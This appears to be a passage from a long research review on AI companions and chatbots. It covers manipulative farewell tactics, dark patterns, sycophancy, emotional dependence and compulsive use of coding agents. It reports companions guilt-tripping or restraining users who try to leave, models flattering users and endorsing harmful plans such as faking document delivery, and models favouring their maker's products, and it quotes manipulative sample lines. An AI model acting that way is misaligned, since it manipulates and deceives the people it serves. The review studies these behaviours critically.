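Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, told Karpas (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026) that he studied goodbyes because they are "a very clear instance when the user wants to leave". He and his colleagues first looked at real conversations from three apps (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). Nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and they did so more often after longer conversations.

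The team then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "It's time for me to head out." The researchers collected 200 replies per app. Their abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", although the users were simulated. Two researchers sorted the replies by hand and identified six manipulative tactics.

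| Tactic | How it works | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Implies that the user cannot leave without permission | 13% |
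| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. The latest version of the paper gives the average for these five apps as 37.4 per cent. An earlier version gave 43 per cent, and the phrase "nearly half" in the newer version's closing discussion is probably left over from it. The newer average leaves out the sixth app, but including it would lower the figure further, to 31.2 per cent, so a revised coding of the replies seems a more likely reason for the drop. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) uses the safer "over one-third" in its summary of De Freitas's August 2026 talk.

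The sixth app, Flourish, used none of the tactics. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and at the time it had neither advertising nor premium extras to sell. A companion app can therefore let users leave without these tactics, but one example is not enough to explain why the other five used them. Advertising alone does not explain how often apps used the tactics. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest, even though Chai had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations.

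Some of the clinginess may also come from users. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive goodbye could come from a character that someone wrote as a jealous boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, developers' instructions or unplanned side effects.

### What "14 times" means

The researchers next tested whether these replies keep people talking. In the first of three experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion the team built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them the required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative line taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

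In a later experiment, a different group of 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional company's app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
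| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The abstract's "up to 14x" compares the first two rows. After a neutral farewell, 100 people sent about 23 more messages in total. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 360. The increase is more than 14 times the starting figure, which was close to zero because most people leave after saying goodbye. Per person, the tactic added between three and four messages and 82 seconds. Someone who stayed 82 seconds longer every night for a month would spend about 41 extra minutes, though the experiment covered a single conversation and people might learn to ignore the line.

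Part of the effect arises because Jessie promised one more thing but did not say it until the participant answered, so anyone who wanted to know had to send at least one message. The participants also said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and some may have been happy to go on.

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Those who stayed longer did not seem to enjoy themselves more, and guilt did not explain their behaviour either. Angrier participants sent more messages and words but did not stay longer, which fits people replying with a quick retort. Curiosity mattered mainly when Jessie's reply appealed to fear of missing out. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations, in which three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had metaphorically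 grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening.

The second experiment compared the fear-of-missing-out line with a neutral farewell after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both. It again raised curiosity, from 52 to 68 points out of 100 after the longer chat, and did not change enjoyment. But measured curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of a message, a small part of the effect in the first experiment. Curiosity is a plausible cause, but much of the effect may have come from users having to reply before hearing the "one more thing".

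After exclusions, the three experiments had 3,458 participants, slightly more than the 3,300 given in the abstract. Only the last two experiments used samples chosen to represent the US population.

### What the tactics cost the company

The more forceful lines carry a commercial risk. Restraint raised the intention to quit by 28 points and emotional neglect by 24. Both also made people more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to think its maker deserved to be sued. Some participants in the first experiment complained on Reddit without being asked, and one wrote that Jessie had turned "possessive and clingy".

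The fear-of-missing-out line kept people in the conversation longest and did not measurably worsen their answers to any of these questions. A company that tested all five lines for time spent and churn would probably keep that one. But these answers came from people who read a single exchange, and they might differ after a year of such messages.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. His own data are more mixed. Readers rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they did not hold it against the company. According to the HBS AI Institute's talk summary, curiosity keeps people in the conversation less when they perceive an intent to manipulate them, so pointing the tactic out to users may help.

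### Deception through a relationship

Traditional dark patterns work through layout, such as a cancel link in pale grey. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), by Shi and colleagues, examines how users perceive a newer kind that uses tone, emotional framing and social cues to serve goals other than the user's. A relationship-based deceptive pattern exploits a bond the user feels with the system, so that leaving or refusing seems like letting somebody down. One example is the reply "I exist solely for you, remember?", which misleads by implying that the companion will spend its time alone if the user leaves.

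Knowing that they are talking to a chatbot does not necessarily protect people. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Karpas that almost all users realize this but respond socially anyway. Karpas compares their response to that of Tamagotchi owners in the 1990s, who grieved over a digital creature on a key chain.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* also addresses whom users hold responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign for a model's plea than for a pale grey link, which somebody had to design. A model can produce a plea that nobody at the company wrote if its training rewarded similar replies.

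The fear-of-missing-out line depends much less on a relationship than the other five. It worked after five minutes with a stranger, and it would make sense coming from a colleague or a shop assistant, so it is the most likely of the six to work in a product that nobody thinks of as a friend.

### How often ordinary chatbots do it

General-purpose chatbots, like companion apps, can encourage attachment. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models with 660 prompts each and used three of those models to judge all the answers. One of its six categories is user retention, defined as trying to create a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. The judges found it in 77 per cent of the relevant answers on average, ranging from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B.

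The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke manipulation, so these figures do not mean that 77 per cent of ordinary conversations contain it. In one prompt, the user calls the chatbot friendly and asks whether it could talk to them every day, and a warm answer could easily count as manipulation. The comparison between models is more useful than the average because every model was given the same prompts. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that the maker's choices matter.

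The judges were also not entirely neutral. When assessing whether models favour their own maker's products, Google's Gemini was more lenient towards Gemini models than the other two judges were. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and their makers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models people use at the end of 2026.

### Winning agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. Kran and colleagues found it in only 13 per cent of answers, but they looked for dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing opinions. Approval of what the user has done is much more common.

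Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of approval in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. Across this and two other sets of prompts, the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

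The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

| Change with the sycophantic model, on a seven-point scale | Imagined disputes | Participants' own conflicts |
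|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

People probably hold firmer views about their own quarrels, which may be why the effects were smaller there. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three-quarters of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval.

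Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. In the live conversations, they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions.

The experiments do not separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism, because the alternative model disapproved of what people had done. Its criticism may have contributed as much to the difference between the groups as the other model's flattery. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, no outsider judged the conflicts, so some of the people who became more certain may have been right.

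The word "dependence" in the title is too strong. The experiments measured people's intention to rely on the model, based on how willing they said they were to come back after one session. They did not test whether anyone's use became compulsive or left them less able to settle a quarrel on their own.

Labelling replies as AI-generated and making their style less human-like both made little difference. In one experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The second group trusted the reply less but was swayed just as much. Another experiment compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral, machine-like one, and the style did not change the effect on people's judgement. An agent that reports in dry bullet points could therefore be as sycophantic and as persuasive as a chatty companion.

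### What carries over to agents that do work

Much of the research on dark patterns and agents, including *DECEPTICON* (2025) and *SusBench* (2025), tests whether agents fall for the tricks on websites, not whether agents use tricks on their own users. An agent that buys unwanted insurance because of a confusing checkout page also harms its user, but the manipulation comes from the website.

The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues is closer, because it measured an assistant discouraging users in an agent-like task, though the users were simulated. The experiments on farewells and sycophancy used only conversation, and Kran and colleagues warn that giving models tools might change how often dark patterns appear. These studies therefore offer clues about the four tactics that seem most natural for an agent, but they did not measure them.

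The closing offer of one more task has the best evidence. Suppose an agent has just filed a month of expenses. It could finish with "I can also claim the $14 taxi from 3 May", which gives the user all the information they need to decide, even if they never reply. It could instead withhold that information, as Jessie does with "one more thing", by saying "I noticed something odd about May. Want to hear it?" An agent that reads its user's email has real discoveries to hint at, so its hint would be more tempting than Jessie's. Saying yes could also start an hour of paid work. It is still conjecture that agents do this often or that it keeps people using them for longer.

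The risk of invented urgency is more speculative, because none of the six farewell tactics involved a false deadline. A travel agent that earns commission might write that a fare will rise at midnight. The traveller delegated the search to avoid checking fares, so they are unlikely to notice if this is false. But real deadlines are among the most useful things an agent can report. A link to the airline's fare conditions would let the traveller check whether a deadline is real.

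AI models also endorse users' plans, including harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues showed models a set of harmful plans, some of them from office life, such as falsely claiming that documents had been sent and returned in the post, or pasting an old supervisor's signature onto new work. Among answers that took a side on the harmful plans, 47 per cent approved. The tendency therefore extends beyond private quarrels, at least when a model gives advice. These results don't show whether an agent would carry out such a plan.

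How such praise affects people's work is also unknown. A user may soon notice a wrong formula, but may wait a year to see the result of raising prices by a fifth. An agent that calls the plan excellent and immediately emails the new price list leaves the user no time to reconsider.

The closest measurement of whether chatbots discourage users from switching or cancelling is how often they favour their own maker's products, for example when a user asks for a ranking of chatbots. In *DarkBench*, they did this in 29 per cent of relevant answers on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 64 per cent for GPT-4. An agent with that bias would give poor advice on whether to replace it.

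An agent is unlikely to beg its user to stay, and the farewell experiments suggest that begging would backfire. A plain warning such as "If you cancel, you will lose 214 saved corrections" seems more likely, and it could be true and helpful. The consultant with the AI travel agent would have been glad to know that leaving meant redoing 45 minutes of corrections. The same warning becomes manipulative if the maker lets users export their corrections and the agent doesn't mention it.

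## Evidence on emotional dependence

Someone who cancels an agent and loses 214 saved corrections has lost some time. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records that users who went to delete a Character.AI account in 2025 were told they would lose "the love that we shared". That message would puzzle most people who use an agent for their expenses, but it could hurt someone who talks to a companion every night. Researchers have tried to measure how strong users' emotional bonds with AI are and whether they leave people worse off. Nearly all of this research concerns conversations with companion apps or chatbots such as ChatGPT.

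### Two kinds of dependency

Many questionnaires about dependence on AI use criteria developed for addiction to gaming or social media. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, has 11 items on symptoms such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control. On a scale like this, someone who uses a chatbot all day to work faster may score about the same as someone who uses it because they are lonely.

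Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, measured two kinds of dependency on language models separately. They wrote 26 statements about using a language model and kept 12 after analysing answers from 526 people in the United Kingdom. Six measure instrumental dependency, which is reliance on a model for tasks and decisions. One of these is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six measure relationship dependency, and include "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option.

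The Large Language Model Dependency Scale gives separate scores for instrumental and relationship dependency, each between 6 and 36. The scoring instructions in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) also include a total of the two, which can mislead. An accountant who scores 30 for instrumental dependency and 8 for relationship dependency gets the same total, 38, as a lonely student with the reverse scores.

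*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation on 386 people in Spain and found the same two halves. People who scored higher on either half also tended to show more signs of internet addiction and to trust the model more. The sample included only people who used a model almost daily or felt dependent on one, so the study cannot show how common dependence is.

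A high score is not evidence of harm. Yankouskaya and colleagues avoided addiction criteria because they did not want to treat sensible habits as an illness. Somebody may also feel less confident without a model because the model improves their decisions. One of the relationship items, "I share details about my private life with it", would work badly for agents, because anyone who connects an email account shares such details whether or not they feel a bond.

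Scales can also miss people who say they are dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent, yet on average this group disagreed with the items on several published dependence scales (LLM-D12 was not among them). The typical member of the group gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they were emotionally dependent. Members typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the other respondents, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. One felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision.

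Most of this sounds like instrumental dependency. The scales may have missed a real problem, or young people may use "dependent" to describe ordinary heavy use. A single survey cannot show which explanation is right or whether frequent use made anyone dependent.

### Looking for overreliance in conversations

A questionnaire works only if people notice their own behaviour and admit to it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people typed. It defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Drawing on earlier research, it lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 harms, such as distress and undermined confidence.

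Three to five people then coded each of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers had already removed conversations that were purely role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2 per cent), and harms appeared in 12 (10.5 per cent). The table lists eight of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Conversations | Instances |
|---|---|---|
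| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 457 |
| Sharing details of private life | 35 | 608 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 201 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 178 |
| Deferring to its judgement on emotional matters | 13 | 87 |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 | 16 |
| Feeling no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 |

The 63.2 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the top two rows make up 62 per cent of all instances and Nguyen and colleagues consider neither behaviour harmful in itself. Both behaviours also closely match items in LLM-D12. The behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance are in the bottom rows.

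Compulsive return may appear rare here because it would have been hard to detect in this data. Only 63 donors had usable timestamps, and half of their chat histories covered no more than a few hours. The messages that showed any of the behaviours were also concentrated, with 61 per cent of them in just five conversations.

The researchers also tested whether three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours automatically. They measured each set-up by its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up scored at least 0.70 and met a second standard for overall accuracy. No set-up found any cases of the other two, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to others.

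A detector's flags would be wrong more often in real use than in this test, because the behaviour is rarer. One in five test messages contained it, but in the donated conversations, people depended on the AI for comfort in about 1.4 per cent of their messages. Suppose a detector finds 80 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other messages. In 100 test messages, it would flag 16 of the 20 real cases and 4 other messages, so 80 per cent of its flags would be right. In 1,000 ordinary messages, it would flag 11 of about 14 real cases and 49 other messages, so less than 20 per cent of its flags would be right.

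The conversations do not show that overreliance leads to harm. The two overlap partly by definition, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment". Other cases are more recognizable as harm, but reliance may not have caused them. One man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He was angry and heartbroken, but a bad reply could have upset him even on his first day with the app.

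### The four-week ChatGPT trial

A randomized trial can show causation, but only for the factors researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the person liked).

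By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time socializing. Every group used ChatGPT, so the results cannot show whether it caused either change. Holidays or the time of year might explain both.

Comparisons between the groups are more informative. Among people who spent the same time with ChatGPT, voice users ended up slightly less emotionally dependent than text users, by 0.07 points on a 1-to-5 scale for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the expressive one. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Even these results are not purely experimental, because the format affected how long people used ChatGPT. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.16, so adjusting for time removes part of the format's effect.

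Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Somebody going through a divorce might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

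### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a long-term smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year yet crave them just as much.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a friendly AI could separate the two in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that made the model seek a relationship with the user, for example through humour, displays of emotion and claims of personal experience. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

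The researchers made five versions and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the other half from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding ones. But sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

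| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, over the whole month | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model between sessions | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People were randomly assigned to the versions, so these differences are good evidence that a warmer manner increases attachment. The warmer manner did not make the model more useful, and it had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest one. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway between Llama's normal manner and the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

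Kirk and colleagues also report that 23 per cent of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their wanting rose while their liking fell. That is below the roughly 28 per cent expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that wanting rose in 68 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41 per cent. The comparison between groups is more useful. One more person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm version also discussed emotional topics.

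The evidence of wanting is weaker than the evidence of attachment because it comes mainly from how sad people felt when conversations ended. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad when an evening class ends without craving it. Forty-four per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones. Participants also had no chance to show compulsive use, because they all followed a set schedule.

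### Loneliness, distress and who seeks out a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The experiments are evidence that these conversations caused the relief, at least for a short session.

Results over longer periods look worse. An article on an app maker's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. A chatbot conversation might help on a bad evening but still increase loneliness over a year if such conversations replace calls to friends. Following people over time helps to show which change came first, but it cannot exclude a third cause, such as a bereavement that increases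 both loneliness and chatbot use.

People in distress are more likely to seek emotional support from AI. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of users in severe distress. If a survey finds that people who confide in chatbots are unhappier than others, much of the difference may therefore predate their chatbot use.

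The same problem affects *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), the most detailed survey of companion users. It covered 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8 per cent named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot.

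Heavier use was generally associated with higher well-being, but people who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than others who used the app as intensively. According to the abstract, this difference was larger among intensive users. The coefficients show why: more intensive use went with higher well-being for other users (0.30) but had almost no association with well-being for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Companionship users therefore did not do worse the more they used the app.

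The pattern is clearer for confiding in the chatbot. Willingness to share personal information was linked to slightly higher well-being among non-companionship users (0.08), but to lower well-being among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Stanford (2026) called the negative link especially striking because confiding in other people tends to go with higher well-being. Zhang and Zhao suspect this is partly because a chatbot has no life of its own to share in return.

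A simpler explanation is that distressed people have more to confide and lower well-being, whatever the chatbot does. Of the donated conversations in which people revealed the most, 61 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. The pattern also depends on the roughly 133 people who named companionship as their main purpose. It was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

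Zhang and colleagues found that users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to turn to AI for companionship, but saw no sign that it made up for the close relationships they lacked. They collected all their data at one point in time and do not claim to show causation.

### When a companion changes

Distress is easier to trace to the product when the company makes a change that users did not ask for. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports Harvard research in which some users grieved when their AI companion got a new personality. De Freitas, who led the farewell experiments, has studied these reactions. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar accounts of grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping from users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. In their own data, a woman who treated her companion as a romantic partner complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers.

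A company decides when to update an AI companion, so a user's mood is unlikely to have caused the update. The update is therefore a plausible cause of the grief that follows. This grief does not show that the relationship was bad for the user, since people also grieve for things that were good for them. The harm may come from the company's power to alter or remove the companion overnight.

### The dispute over the word "addiction"

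Some users are sure they are addicted. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and identified three types of chatbot addiction. In escapist roleplay, people become absorbed in stories they write with the chatbot. In the pseudosocial type, the chatbot serves as a friend or partner. In the third type, the epistemic rabbit hole, users pursue knowledge. This type is the most likely to occur with a chatbot that isn't sold as a companion. The researchers think all three types let users get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

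In the posts, people described conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop, both standard signs of behavioural addiction. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they were likely to find accounts that resembled addiction. The posts cannot show how common the problem is, or whether the chatbot caused it or an existing problem took a new form.

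A review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* reached a more sceptical conclusion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes the review as finding that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies fall short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review instead describes a wide spectrum of involvement. Psychologists generally use "attachment" for a bond in which one person relies on another for comfort and security and is distressed by separation. The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting, which is only part of that definition.

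The closest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognizes. It requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite the harm, typically for 12 months. A four-week trial is too short to establish such a pattern. The reviewers are right that nobody has yet shown a distinct addiction, but this is partly because the studies have been so short.

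Calling heavy use an addiction may lead clinicians to treat people who have only found something helpful, but if clinicians require a full diagnosis before taking a complaint seriously, they may turn away people who cannot stop. The term "dependence" avoids some of this trouble because researchers can ask whether use is compulsive or displaces contact with other people without first deciding whether it is an illness.

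### What applies to agents that do tasks

People seek companionship from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as well as from companion apps (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, *Tool or Companion?*, 2026). Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants before their trial and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more of them had used a general-purpose model than a companion app. Some people will probably confide in an agent too, especially if it has a name and has already read in their email that they have had a bad week.

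The trial suggests that an agent's manner will matter more than its memory. Participants could easily tell whether their model remembered earlier chats, but memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. Memory moved people about 3 points towards seeing the model as a friend, while a relationship-seeking manner moved them by more than 14. However, a month of short chats is a limited test of memory. An agent may have years of a user's letters and plans, and people may feel differently about an agent that has so much information about them.

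Avoiding personal subjects may not be enough to prevent dependence. In the ChatGPT trial, the link between longer use and emotional dependence was stronger for people who discussed non-personal topics than for those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues compare these non-personal conversations to the use of a general assistant. That comparison is loose, because participants were discussing questions such as how historical events shaped modern technology, not having ChatGPT do work for them. The finding also depends on how long people chose to talk. It is therefore a reason to study agents, but not evidence about them.

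An agent that files invoices overnight and sends a forty-second summary involves far less conversation than either trial did, so findings about sadness and friendship probably have little bearing on it. The young adults who called themselves dependent are a closer match for its users, since they turned to a chatbot many times a day for answers and decisions but rarely for company. An always-available agent could encourage the same habit, and a questionnaire about love or loneliness would not detect it.

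The companion research is most relevant to agents that chat with users about their lives in a warm, personal style. Makers can choose a different style. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones, and their liking for the cold versions grew over the weeks. A maker that tested both styles for only one day would probably choose the warm one.

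## Evidence on dependence at work: compulsive use and loss of skill

People can come to depend on a work agent even if its manner is cold. Critics claim that people cannot stop using work agents, that they overestimate the benefit, and that they lose skills or never acquire them. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A developer might easily stop using the agent each evening, know exactly how much time it saved, and still have forgotten how to track down a bug. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who took up agents early.

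### Accounts of compulsive use

The evidence that people cannot stop using agents is mostly anecdotal. In Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described spending 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, could not sleep for months after switching to coding agents and eventually needed prescription medication. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) draws on interviews with nearly a dozen developers. One, a security architect called Chuck, often codes with AI into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car during the workday. Another, the founder Bhavin Sheth, used to stop for the night when he got stuck on a problem, but said that with an agent "you just keep moving".

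Some of the pressure came from how companies charge for the tools. A subscription often includes an allowance that expires at the end of the day or month, and stopping with some of it unused felt like waste to Karpathy and to Naz Avo, another founder. Karpathy felt "extremely nervous" when he had tokens left near the end of the month, and rushed to use them up. Avo skipped sleep because he had not reached his daily limits.

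These stories show that some people lose sleep over coding agents, but not how many or why. Journalists tend to choose striking cases, and several of these people run companies. Rousseau blames a design that works like a slot machine, while Chuck admits he was also racing to have a great idea before somebody else did. Axios points out that programmers pulled all-nighters long before AI.

Long hours alone do not show compulsion, and few of the accounts describe someone who tried to stop and failed. Sheth set a fixed stopping time and found it helped a bit. After a couple of months, Avo decided to close his laptop by six, and thought his work improved. In *Agent Psychosis*, Armin Ronacher describes his two months of excessive prompting in the past tense. Rousseau's insomnia is harder to dismiss, because it lasted for months and needed treatment.

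Accounts from outside programming are rarer. In *My AI agent is making me lamer*, Desai (2026) describes personal agents that kept the inbox nearly empty and handled neglected errands. Desai had expected to spend the saved time on things like art and magazines, but was instead in front of the television at ten at night, asking the agent about discounts. The agents had also suggested better outings than Desai's own ideas. Desai quotes another user who sent 677 messages in five days, or about 135 a day, to Instinct, an agent that people text. But he was new to the product and delighted with it, and five days is too short to distinguish a habit from a novelty.

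### Surveys and activity logs

For *The AI Coding Addiction Report*, Spektor (2026) surveyed 305 developers who used AI coding tools at least weekly. Spektor works for Coddy Tech, which teaches people to code. According to 商傳媒's *八成開發者陷AI寫碼依賴困境 生產力迷思恐釀職場倦怠* (2026), 43 per cent had kept coding after hours when they had meant to stop, 32 per cent had delayed sleep, and 39 per cent found it harder to detach from work. These figures do not measure how often developers worked late or delayed sleep. Half of the developers also reported that their employers expected more output because of the tools, which could explain some of the late nights without any compulsion.

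Logs avoid some of the problems of self-reports. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an analysis of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track engineering work. With AI, developers merged 27.2 per cent more packages of code into their projects and made 19.6 per cent more code submissions outside their normal hours. The increase in submissions could reflect faster work rather than longer hours. If an agent helps someone finish a fifth more work per hour, their submissions outside normal hours will rise by about a fifth even if they work the same hours. Multitudes' interviews did suggest that developers were working longer, but its founder linked the extra hours to pressure to get more done.

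Pressure from managers cannot fully explain why employees work more after adopting AI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company that did not require its staff to use AI. Employees still took on more tasks and worked longer hours after adopting it, and some began prompting it during lunch, breaks and meetings. LeadDev also reported workplace-tracking data showing that time spent on every kind of activity rose, with messaging up 145 per cent. Early adopters may already have been taking on more work, so AI may not have caused all of these increases.

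More work also affects people differently. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31 per cent of technical staff who used agents reported a higher mental load because of them, but 51 per cent reported a lower one. Mental load was barely correlated with the hours people thought they had saved (0.11), so an agent can save somebody a lot of time and still leave them exhausted. Willison (2026) reports that the programmer Steve Yegge has needed more sleep since he started using agents and considers four hours a day a realistic pace.

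### Felt and measured speed

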